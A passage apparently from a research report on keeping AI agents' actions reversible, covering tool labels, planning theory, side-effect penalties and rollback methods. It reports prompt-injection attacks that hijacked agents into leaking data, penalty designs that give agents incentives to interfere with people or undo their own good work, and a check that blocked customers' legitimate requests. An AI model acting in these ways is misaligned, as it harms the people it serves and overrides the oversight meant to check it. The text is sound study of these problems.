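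Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels with help from an AI system and rated 148 of the tools. His ratings matched the labels for 75 tools. He rated 67 tools less reversible than their labels indicated and six more reversible. He disagreed most with the R1 labels, agreeing with one of 31 and rating the other 30 tools less reversible. The disagreements were partly over whether to count outsiders who might notice a change, and over who could carry out the recovery.

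Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches suggested by the AI, so the 51% match does not measure the list's accuracy. But the disagreement over R1 still matters, because an agent may make R1 changes without asking first. If a co-author disagrees with nearly all of the R1 labels, other organisations will probably apply them differently too.

### Undoing a step can erase someone else's

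Even when a step is correctly labeled reversible, undoing it can erase work that other people did afterward. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried to remove the agent's edit. In all eight tests with a later edit, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit brought back the original file exactly but erased the colleague's work.

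A more careful method restores the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. When tested, it protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. Another method, also more careful, merges the versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

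A test with SQLite, a database program, gave a similar result. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also destroyed the colleague's row. The database matched its original state, so an evaluation that compared only the states before the agent acted and after recovery would count this as a complete success.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested an undo method in Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code. The method removes the most recent commit, or recorded set of changes. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the method removed the colleague's commit from the recorded history and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file remained on disk.

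Under the planners' definition, an action is reversible if the earlier state can be restored. But once a colleague has built on the changed state, people usually want the state that would exist if the agent had not acted but everyone else had, and no saved copy contains that state.

Whether a call can be undone can also depend on circumstances you can't tell from the tool's name. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsent text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

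Waghmare and Sufi chose these small experiments to test particular claims about recovery. The results show that such failures happen, but not how often. The later edits also came one at a time, so the experiments did not test what happens when a colleague is typing while the recovery runs.

### A rule that uses the agent's earlier calls

Reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may sending a message, but an agent that does both can leak the file. Waghmare and Sufi include a rule for this. Once an agent has read data during a session, the rule raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

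The researchers tested the session rule on 2,158 recorded runs from two sets of agent tests, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, the testers had planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link it to a particular call. The session rule would have stopped that call for approval in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval before every change. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the session rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

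All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out, since a web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. When the researchers treated these visits as ordinary reading, the session rule also caught only 18 cases. A replay of old recordings cannot show whether a person would have refused the calls or what the agent would have done next.

The rule shows that a check can use an agent's history without asking many more questions. But it uses only one kind of fact, and the replay started every run with an empty history. If a real system did the same, an agent that read a file on Monday could send its contents out in a new session on Tuesday without triggering the rule.

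### Searching for a way back

Another approach is to look for actions that would undo a proposed call. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a handwritten list of which tools reverse or compensate for which others. Each entry has a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score 1, one that leaves a cancellation fee scores less, and an action with effects that nobody can take back scores 0. The program searches the list for a complete way to undo the call and compares it with the current data. If it finds none, or only one that scores below 0.80, it blocks the call.

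The program scores a series of undoing steps by its lowest-scoring step. This catches a single disastrous step but ignores accumulation, because fifty steps that each score 0.81 get the same overall score as one. The program also adds up the losses along each route back, but it uses the sum only to choose between routes that have already passed, so even a large total never blocks anything.

On simulated airline tasks, the check improved the average score of four of the six models tested, but across airline, retail and telecom tasks it helped in eight of 18 combinations of model and task. The retail score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, possibly because the check blocked customers' legitimate requests for returns and exchanges.

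The search may not have caused the improvements. On the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues also tested a version that could use only exact inverses. None of the airline tools had one, so this version refused nearly every change. It raised one small model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search in the same tests. Kang and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown any benefit beyond cautious refusal. They also never carried out the undo steps the program found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

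### What a ratio says about a sequence

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when a user changes her mind while an agent is working. It defines a task's *reversibility ratio*, ρ, as the share of the available tools whose actions either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If eight of an agent's ten tools qualify, ρ is 0.8.

The ratio is based on the tools an agent has, not on how often it uses each one. Zhai and colleagues state that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n steps that are unavoidably hard to undo, or at least 20 in every 100 when ρ is 0.8. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The actual number in 100 steps could range from zero, if the agent only reads files, to 100, if it only sends emails.

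Counting the steps actually taken would solve this problem, but the count is the same whatever order the steps are in. Order can matter a great deal, as it did when the benefits office changed its record format before the tax authority connected. A ratio also gives every step equal weight. If 99 of an agent's 100 steps were reversible, the remaining one could have been sending an unnecessary email or deleting the only copy of a database.

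Even a ratio of 1 guarantees a way back only under the conditions discussed earlier, such as nobody else acting in the meantime. Zhai and colleagues give creating a file and deleting it as an example of an exact inverse, but if someone else has written in the file, deleting it also removes their work. The ratio could still help a developer choose between two sets of tools for the same job.

Their method for handling a changed request does look at the agent's earlier steps. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, undoes what it can from that point on, and continues from there. In tests with simulated tools, its results averaged 3.07 out of 5, close to the 3.17 for starting again. It discarded less than one completed step per run, compared with about 11 when starting again.

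As printed, though, the procedure undoes the oldest step first, whereas the argument from inverses requires undoing the newest first. The order doesn't matter if the steps are independent. But if an agent has created a folder and then put a file in it, many systems won't delete the folder until the file is gone.

### How rarely agents can undo outside effects

A label such as "compensable" is useful only if someone can carry out the compensation. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. By its count, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any form of rollback.

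The 27 is a rough estimate. Two people separately classified a sample of the works, and they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback. The figure also combines correcting a fact in the agent's own memory, unwinding a half-finished task, and reversing something already done in the outside world, such as a payment. Outside effects are the hardest to reverse, and Ding and colleagues say that rollback of these effects is rarer than the total suggests. None of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much is lost or what it costs.

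Banks can refund payments and many databases keep backups, so agents don't have to provide every recovery method themselves. But somebody has to know which action to reverse. According to Ding and colleagues, the main tests of agents that act on outside systems check whether an action was correct but not whether it left a record that would help someone undo it.

### The benefits office under the check

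Suppose an agent manages the office's handover by changing one setting each month, and the office rates each change using the five classes. This table shows one plausible way to rate the twelve changes.

| Change | Class when made | Director asked? | Needed to undo it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: draft letters | R1 | No | Staff to write letters |
| February: sort claims by urgency | R1 | No | Staff to sort claims |
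| March: check documents | R1 | No | Staff trained to check them |
| April: calculate payments | R2 | Yes | Staff who know the payment rules |
| May: assign cases to caseworkers | R1 | No | A supervisor to assign them |
| June: move records to a new format | R1 | No | Half a year of records converted, two agencies' links rebuilt |
| July: approve simple claims | R2 | Yes | Staff to decide them |
| August: renew existing claims | R2 | Yes | Staff to review them |
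| September: connect the tax authority | R3 | Yes | The tax authority's cooperation |
| October: connect the housing department | R3 | Yes | The housing department's cooperation |
| November: decide most other claims | R2 | Yes | Experienced staff to decide them |
| December: draft replies to complaints | R1 | No | One changed setting |

Six of the twelve steps go ahead without the director's approval. She approves the other six because she could still reverse each one that month. A stricter reviewer might put January's step in R4, because claimants will read the letters. The director would then have to approve that step too, but she would still be judging only one month's change. In the original story, reviewing all twelve steps herself did not help.

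The June change passes the check even though it later becomes one of the hardest to undo. The rating is reasonable in June because the agent has saved a complete copy of the old records and can restore them, and no outsider uses the new format yet.

No single request includes the total needed to undo all the changes. If undoing each of the four R2 changes would take 40% of the director's reversal budget, she can approve all four, although undoing them together would take 160%. A budget approved in advance would prevent this only if it covered all four changes together.

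The agent's requests also don't show when the time for recovery runs out. If the office keeps its copy of the old records for ninety days, a routine clean-up deletes it in September. The agent makes no call at that point, so the check does not run, and the log still lists the June change as R1. Keeping the copy longer would only partly help, because restoring it in December would erase every claim received since June.

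When the tax authority asks to connect, it describes the access it wants but doesn't mention that the connection will make the June format harder to abandon. The housing department might build its daily process on the new records several weeks after it gets access, and on its own computers, where the office's check does not run.

The loss of staff never appears as a request, because the agent has not dismissed anyone and leaving a vacancy unfilled requires no tool call. Yet most of what the director would need in December was lost when the caseworkers left.

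The check could account for all this if someone gave it the number of caseworkers, the date when the saved copy expires and a list of the agencies using the records. It would also have to re-rate earlier steps. In December it would rate the January change R3, because returning to handwritten letters would by then require recruitment. If the office had re-rated all its earlier steps each month, the director could have seen the rating change while many of the caseworkers were still there.

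## Can reversibility be computed for a whole plan?

If the director of the benefits office had re-rated her earlier steps every month, she would have seen that she was losing the ability to undo them, but only as it happened. In January, she could instead have asked whether the office could return to its January state after all twelve changes. A computer can try to answer this before anyone acts, if someone describes the office to it as a set of facts and a list of actions that change them.

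### A way back is another plan

A plan that takes the office from state s₀ to state sₙ is reversible if another plan leads from sₙ back to s₀. Checking this is itself a planning problem, with sₙ as the start and s₀ as the goal.

If every action has one certain result and nobody else acts, a plan is reversible exactly when each of its steps is. If each step can be undone, undoing them in reverse order undoes the plan. Conversely, suppose a plan leads from A to B to C, and there is a way from C back to A. Someone at B can then return to A by going on to C first. Daum, Torralba and colleagues prove a broader version in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*: every reachable state has a way back to the start if and only if every action is undoable wherever it can occur. Under these conditions, checking the whole plan gives the same yes-or-no answer as checking each step, but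 it can change the estimate of the effort required, because the way back may be shorter than undoing every step in turn.

In *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber give an example in which an agent moves a block four times and then undoes all four moves by carrying it back once. They also point out that a fixed set of undoing instructions may exist for a sequence but not for its individual steps. For example, there is no fixed instruction for undoing "set the thermostat to 20", because the earlier setting could have been anything. But if the step before it was "lower the thermostat from 18 to 16", the instruction for undoing both is "set it to 18".

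Finding a way back can be very hard. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow 2³⁰ states, over a billion. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that deciding whether an action is reversible, when its outcome is certain, is as hard as planning in general. Both problems are PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve them with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case.

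Looking only for short ways back helps less than one might expect. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows that checking for a short way back is harder than finding a short plan. One reason is that the computer generally isn't given the state it has to return to, as *On Reversing Actions* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2007) explains. The director would avoid this problem because she knows what her office looks like in January.

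Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. Daum and colleagues tested 35 operations that administrators use to manage rented computers on Amazon's cloud service, and checking whether they could be undone took about 15 seconds in total. Another test involved switching off an instrument on a satellite. Switching it on again erases its calibration, so the satellite has to turn towards a calibration target and recalibrate. The computer needed over four minutes to find a way to undo the action, with 20 ordinary actions and six observations.

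A way back can also be easy to compute but too long to use. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) gives a fast method for a restricted class of reversible problems that includes the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs one at a time. Moving 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, and so does moving them back. The solution can be described briefly because it repeats the same patterns, but carrying it out still requires making every move.

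### Possible return and guaranteed return

Many actions have more than one possible result. Med and colleagues call an action *weakly reversible* if, whatever the result, the agent might get back to the state it started from. The action is *strongly reversible* if the agent has a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that is certain to get it back eventually. Strong reversibility is harder to check, and any general method for checking it takes exponential time in the worst case.

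This certainty depends on the fairness assumption that each possible result of an action will eventually happen if the agent keeps trying it. That is reasonable for a product that goes in and out of stock, but much less so for a tax authority that has decided not to rebuild its connection, since asking again may never change the answer.

Canonaco and colleagues add costs to both definitions. An action's *weak budget* covers the lowest-cost successful return from each of its possible results, while its *strong budget* covers the most that a guaranteed return could cost. In their shopping example, adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1. Placing an order has a weak budget of 12 but no finite strong budget, because the item may keep going out of stock.

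They calculate budgets only for single actions, but in the same example the whole purchase is easier to undo than its last step. Suppose the agent starts with no item selected, then searches, adds an item to the cart and orders it. To get back to having no item selected, it can cancel the order for 1 or return the item for 10. It never has to find the item again, so the plan has a strong budget of 10. A step-by-step check with a limit of 10 would have stopped the agent at the order, even though the agent could undo the whole purchase within that limit.

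Canonaco and colleagues also prove a rule for combining budgets. Suppose one policy undoes an action from some states within a budget of k₁, and another undoes it from other states within a budget of k₂. If the two policies do not interfere with each other, a combined policy needs at most the larger of k₁ and k₂, because the agent is in only one of these states and undoes the action only once. The rule doesn't apply to a sequence, because an agent that undoes fifty steps one by one needs enough budget for all fifty.

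They also give a quick test for rejecting an action. The computer estimates the cost of returning, using an estimate that is never too high. If the estimate is over budget, the true cost must be too. For example, once an item has shipped, the agent has to pay 10 to return it whatever else it does, so it can rule out a budget of 9 without working out the remaining steps. An action that passes the test may still be over budget, since the true cost may be well above the estimate.

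When every action cost 1, this test rejected 788 of 1,178 benchmark actions at a budget of 1, but only 64 at a budget of 10. It never rejected an action that the full calculation had shown to be reversible within budget.

The full benchmark had 1,871 actions from 20 planning problems. Canonaco and colleagues found a possible way back for 900 of them. Of these 900, 383 had a guaranteed way back with a limited cost, and another 506 had one with no cost limit. They proved 158 actions irreversible and could not classify the other 813. These proportions are weak evidence about actions in general, because 504 of the 506 come from a single problem about air travel. The cost limits are upper bounds, since the search considered only some of the possible ways back.

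### Penalising agents for closing off options

Planners need a list of actions and their effects. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so its developers may have no such list. An agent rewarded only for carrying boxes quickly might break a vase in its way. In the late 2010s, researchers tried to prevent such side effects by reducing the reward when an agent's actions made other states harder to reach.

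Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, *relative reachability*, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They score how easily an agent in state x can reach state y as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over the agent's possible policies. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99 and a state 20 steps away scores about 0.82. The penalty compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′:

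d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum covers every state y in S and counts only losses of reachability. The developers subtract β × d from the agent's reward, so a higher β makes the agent more cautious. If an action leaves an earlier state 20 steps away instead of one, that state adds about 0.17 to the sum. If γ were 1, it would add nothing, because R would measure only the chance of ever getting back.

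Nobody can calculate this sum for a realistic environment, because there are far too many states. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed an alternative, *attainable utility preservation*, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It replaces the list of all states with a few extra goals, which the agent should remain able to pursue even though it earns nothing for them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could achieve on goal i, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a now and then did its best. If ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

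P(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent receives R(s, a) − λ × P(s, a)/C(s), where R is now its ordinary reward and λ sets how cautious it is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that a natural choice for C(s) is the total the agent could achieve on these goals after doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, which makes it less attractive for an agent to manipulate its environment to protect particular abilities.

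### Twenty small steps and three baselines

The baseline determines whether such a penalty catches gradual change. Suppose a robot leaves one crate a day in a hall with room for 100, while staff fill two spaces a day with an exhibition. A developer stops the robot from adding a crate if the measured change in free space would exceed five spaces. The real methods subtract a penalty instead, but a fixed limit makes the baselines easier to compare. If the robot carried on for 20 days, 40 spaces would be left.

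| Baseline | Free spaces in the baseline on day 20 | Measured change | When the limit stops the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 100 | 60 | Day 2 |
| The robot did nothing from the start | 60 | 20 | Day 6 |
| The robot did nothing today | 41 | 1 | Never |

Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the robot for changes the staff make. From day 3, the staff alone have used more than five spaces, and the robot could reduce the measured change by throwing out their exhibits. Krakovna and colleagues showed this problem in a simulated restaurant, where a penalty based on the starting state gave the agent a reason to stop a customer from eating sushi, because eating it is irreversible.

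Comparing the hall with what it would be like if the robot had never acted removes the staff's share and gives the correct total of 20. But this baseline can give an agent an incentive to undo its own good work. In another of their simulations, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

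If the baseline is doing nothing for just the current step, the agent has no reason to put the vase back, because once the vase is off the belt, it stays safe if the agent does nothing. However, each day's comparison starts with the robot's earlier crates already in the hall, so this baseline ignores them too, and the robot never has a reason to take them out.

Attainable utility preservation normally uses this last baseline, but dividing by C(s) makes it somewhat sensitive to accumulated change. If free space is the only extra goal, the first crate reduces it from 98 to 97, a loss of about 1%. The twentieth reduces it by about 2.4%, and on day 33, when the robot would leave one space instead of two, the loss is 50%. The penalty becomes severe only when the hall is nearly full.

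Adding up the daily changes would keep a record of earlier changes without rewarding the robot for undoing good work. But a total that counts every change also discourages useful reversals. A robot that puts in ten crates and then takes them all out would have a total of 20, even though the hall was back to normal. The developers would have to specify which of the robot's effects were wanted to give it credit for removing the crates but not for returning the vase to the belt.

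### Results from small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares on a board. With relative reachability and the step-by-step baseline, the agent neither interfered with the sushi nor put the vase back. Turner and colleagues then compared variants of their own method against a reachability penalty in several gridworlds, and the results favoured their method. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reprints their surprising finding that the agent behaved cautiously but still did its task even when the extra goals were random.

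Random goals may work because many goals require the same things, such as not being stuck in a corner. If so, developers don't have to know in advance which options will matter. In 2020 Turner and other colleagues reported that even one random goal helped an agent avoid many side effects in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated world.

These experiments showed that such penalties can work in simulations, where researchers choose the side effects and can count them. The boards were too simple to have dependencies like the benefits office's. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends the approach to other scoring methods and adjusts λ as the agent works, which gives a statistical guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But a low rate is not enough to keep a long sequence reversible, because one bad outcome per thousand steps still means about ten in 10,000,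 and one of those might be the loss of the only backup.

### Learning which changes are hard to reverse

An agent can also learn from experience which changes tend to be permanent. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of two observations from an agent's past came first. If a vase is whole in one observation and broken in the other, the order is obvious, so the change is probably irreversible. If a door is open in one and closed in the other, the classifier can do little better than guess. In simple tasks, agents that avoided apparently irreversible actions caused no side effects, even without seeing the task's reward.

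The classifier compares moments that are close together, so it can miss a ratchet. Suppose a process moves one step forward 55% of the time and one step back 45% of the time. Over a single step, the order is hard to guess and the change looks reversible. But after 400 steps, the process has moved forward overall in more than 97% of cases. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for its fixed time window and for using one threshold for every situation. It proposes a running estimate of reversibility over an adjustable number of steps, and a way to roll back mistakes. Rolling back is much easier in a simulator, which can reload a saved state, than in an office.

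The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar classifier to judge whether its current state is irreversible, and can ask for human help if it is. This is useful for a robot stuck in a corner, but by then the agent has reached the state that a whole-plan assessment is meant to avoid.

### Staying where recovery is possible

Sometimes people don't need to return to the starting state, as long as they can stay within acceptable limits. In *viability theory*, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin helped to develop, the *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps a system within its limits forever. If K is the set of acceptable states, then

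Viab(K) = {x in K : some sequence of actions from x keeps the system in K at all future times}

A town has 240 tonnes of fish in its lake, and the stock grows by 10% a year before fishing. The town must catch at least 20 tonnes a year to feed itself and never wants the stock to fall below 100. The stock must be at least 200 for a year's growth to replace a catch of 20, so the viability kernel is every stock of 200 or more. A stock of 190 is still within the town's limits, but even with the smallest permitted catch it shrinks to 189 after one year and falls below 100 in year 25.

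Suppose that every year the town catches 2 tonnes more than the stock grows. Until the stock reaches 200 in the twentieth year, the town can reverse the decline by cutting its catch to 20. In the twenty-first year the stock falls to 198, and the town can no longer recover without going hungry. Nothing visible happens that year, and the stock is still nearly twice its lower limit. A check against the kernel would detect this step, but a check against the limits would not detect a problem for decades.

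To compute a kernel, a program can start with all the acceptable states, delete those from which every action leads out of the set, and repeat until nothing is left to delete. This is easy when a single number describes the state, such as the stock of fish. With ten numbers that can each take 100 values, there are 10²⁰ states to check, so researchers use approximations for larger problems.

### What the calculation can miss

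All these calculations depend on the model. If the director's model left out the housing department's daily feed, the computer would find a way back to the old record format when in practice there was none. A missing fact can also make a reversible action look irreversible. Daum and colleagues describe an earlier tool that wrongly classified starting a stopped cloud computer as impossible to undo, because its model omitted the fact that a stopped computer has no internet address.

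Other people are hard to model even when the model includes them. The director could treat the housing department's reply to a request for help as an action with two possible results, yes or no. Her plan might then be weakly reversible, because the department could agree, but not strongly reversible, because it could refuse. Neither label gives the probability that it will agree. Requiring strong reversibility would rule out nearly every plan that involves another organisation, but nearly all of them would be allowed if weak reversibility were enough.

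Uncertainty also multiplies over a long plan. If each of twelve steps has three possible results, the year could go in 3¹² = 531,441 ways. The director may also change the later steps as she learns more, so the plan she assesses in January may not be the one she carries out.

Someone also has to decide what counts as restored. Daum and colleagues propose *rectifiability*, a looser standard than exact return. An action is rectifiable if a later plan can make everything true again that was true before, even if some new facts are also true. This suits planning problems in which extra facts never do harm. In the benefits office, though, a new fact could be harmful, such as another agency having a copy of every claimant's file. Relative reachability has a different problem. It gives all states equal weight, so losing the ability to pay claims could count for no more than losing the ability to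 put a chair back.

A model with missing dependencies can still be good enough to reject a plan. Suppose the director's reversal budget is one month's payroll, £140,000, and recruiting and training a caseworker costs £8,000. Replacing eighteen caseworkers would cost £144,000, so if she expects at least that many to leave during the year, she can reject or change the plan in January. She could be wrong if there is a cheaper way to get staff back, such as borrowing them from another office. But she wouldn't need to know about the record format or the housing department's feed, because including them could only raise the cost.

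## What keeps a long sequence reversible in practice?

An assessment in January can rule out some plans, but the director can't foresee everything that will happen by December, so she also needs ways to keep the work reversible as it proceeds. Programmers, legislatures and airlines have developed methods that could help.

### Pairing each step with a way to undo it

A database *transaction* is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. While it runs, the database usually locks the records involved so that nobody else can change them, which causes long delays if a job lasts hours or days. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into a *saga*, a sequence of short transactions, each paired with a compensating transaction that can make up for it later.

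Suppose a program books a flight (T₁), a hotel (T₂) and a train (T₃). Each booking takes effect immediately, so other customers can keep using the system. If the train is full, the program cancels the hotel (C₂) and then the flight (C₁), so the sequence is T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁. The customer ends up with either the whole trip or no bookings.

Cancelling the booking subtracts one from the current count instead of restoring a saved copy. If the flight had 40 bookings before this one and three other people have booked since, it now has 44, and the compensation leaves 43. Restoring the old figure of 40 would also erase the other three people's bookings, much as Waghmare and Sufi erased a colleague's work by restoring a saved file.

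A compensation can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledge that a bug in one can leave the system unable to finish or abandon the saga. They suggest having backup code ready or asking a programmer to fix the problem by hand.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of AI agents. Its travel-booking design also records cancellation deadlines, running costs and dependencies between bookings. Cancelling may incur a fee, so even a successful compensation may not refund the customer in full. The experiments used planning puzzles. In one, a flight arrives three hours late on Thanksgiving, and Claude 3.7's revised schedule for the family leaves the oven unattended. Such puzzles test whether a system keeps track of its constraints, but not whether a hotel will give a refund.

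### Undoing a failed attempt before the next one

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to repair failures in cloud computing. An agent runs a batch of up to 20 commands, then scores the system's condition based on alerts, broken service agreements and lost capacity. If the score is worse than before the batch, another agent undoes the commands, newest first. STRATUS rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

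With GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed nine of 13 test failures when it could undo a failed attempt before trying again. It fixed only three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had a single attempt. On another set of tests it fixed nine of 18, but in eight problems it relied on the simulated faults disappearing after a restart, which Chen and colleagues say may not work on real faults.

The formal guarantee is that no completed batch leaves the system in worse health than when the failure was detected. A hundred accepted batches could still produce a healthy system whose original configuration nobody can restore. The guarantee also assumes that undoing works perfectly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, says that the evidence for rollback and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test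 systems. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

### Returning to a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that a system can return to. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves one at each decision, containing an agent's working files and its context (the text the model works from). When the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The program adds this note to the restored context.

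They tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. The table shows how often two OpenAI models met every requirement in an assignment.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety check on every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Return to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

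In one assignment, agents had to leave six deliberately faulty files unchanged, but a wrong setting caused the files to be overwritten. An agent that carried on after the mistake made new faulty files, which did not match the originals. An agent with checkpoints went back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs it had already finished, and met every requirement.

The safety check, which used a small model to look for unsafe actions, greatly reduced GPT-5.4's success, but a different step-by-step check might do better. The gains from checkpoints may be smaller on other tasks, because Zhuang and colleagues built their own assignments around work with many operations that are hard to undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, returning to checkpoints raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

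*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what an agent should remember after returning to an earlier checkpoint. If an agent takes a key from a drawer in a simulated house and later returns to a checkpoint from before it did so, it no longer has the key, but knowing where the key was is still useful. The method keeps such lessons separate from claims about the agent's current situation. It uses a reviewing model to decide whether to go back and another step to look for the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem.

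The experiments covered three models on household tasks, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. For each model, the method's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best of five alternatives. It scored lower than an alternative in one of the nine separate comparisons, with 50.7% against 52.6% on the general questions. With one model, DeepSeek-V3, the method succeeded in 76.8% of science tasks, compared with 69.4% when it went back without keeping the lessons and 70.5% when it kept the lessons without going back.

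Checkpoints cover only what the system can save and write back. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace but cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. If an agent orders a part and then returns to a checkpoint from before the order, the supplier still has the order. The restored context contains no record of it, so the agent may order the part again unless its note includes the order. A developer could use checkpoints for the files and a saga for the order, with cancellation as the compensation.

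### A limit on the total

Canonaco and colleagues calculate budgets for single actions. The director could instead limit the cost of returning the office to how it was in January, and estimate that cost again before each step. Suppose, as before, that her limit is £140,000 and replacing a caseworker costs £8,000. Converting each month's records back costs £6,000, and rebuilding each outside agency's connection costs £30,000.

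| End of month | Caseworkers gone | Replacing them | Converting records | Rebuilding connections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2 | £16,000 | £0 | £0 | £16,000 |
| June | 10 | £80,000 | £6,000 | £0 | £86,000 |
| July | 13 | £104,000 | £12,000 | £0 | £116,000 |
| August | 17 | £136,000 | £18,000 | £0 | £154,000 |
| September | 21 | £168,000 | £24,000 | £30,000 | £222,000 |
| December | 34 | £272,000 | £42,000 | £60,000 | £374,000 |

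With a forecast of four more departures in August, she would stop before that month's step, when the system starts renewing existing claims. She would not have stopped if she had added up the original estimates instead. If undoing each step in its own month would have cost £5,000, the total by December would be only £60,000.

But refusing the August step is not enough. If four caseworkers leave anyway and another month's records arrive in the new format, the total still reaches £154,000. Filling two vacancies would reduce it to £138,000, but September's records would then take it over the limit even if nobody else left. She would have to return to the old format, keep more staff or openly accept a higher limit.

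Unlike a stopping rule for a failing project, this rule applies even when the new system works well. It also needs a fixed baseline. If the director started counting from zero every January, the cost of restoring the office could rise by £140,000 each year. Privacy losses can accumulate in the same way when a privacy budget renews daily.

### Laws that expire unless renewed

A *sunset clause* ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law or agency, whereas normally opponents need a majority to end it.

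Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states soon adopted their own. By 1990, according to a survey by Richard Kearney, about a third of these states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system. Since the late 1970s, Texas has abolished about 40 agencies and merged others, but most of the agencies it reviewed have survived, often with changes.

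A sunset clause can end a law that would otherwise have continued, but lawmakers can also remove the expiry date when they renew the law. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020, when Congress could not agree on another extension. A 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. These well-known cases are not a representative sample.

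An expiry date keeps a sequence reversible only if it falls while the old arrangement can still take over, because expiry doesn't restore what was there before. If the benefits office's authority to use its AI system had run out in December, the office would have had six caseworkers and no system.

### Practising a skill that machines usually perform

Airliners fly on autopilot for most of a typical flight, but pilots have to take over if it fails. US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train them in simulators to fly by hand in difficult conditions, such as when airspeed readings are unreliable.

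Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments had held up fairly well, though many rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. Practice at the controls may therefore miss some of the skills that pilots are most likely to lose.

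Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) found that pilots with more recent practice flew simulated approaches more accurately. They compared pilots with different jobs, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the result. Neither study measured the effect of the US rules.

The director could similarly have her caseworkers decide some claims without the system each month. Judging by Casner's results, they should practise spotting mistakes and choosing what to do next, as well as filling in forms.

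### Reviewing projects together

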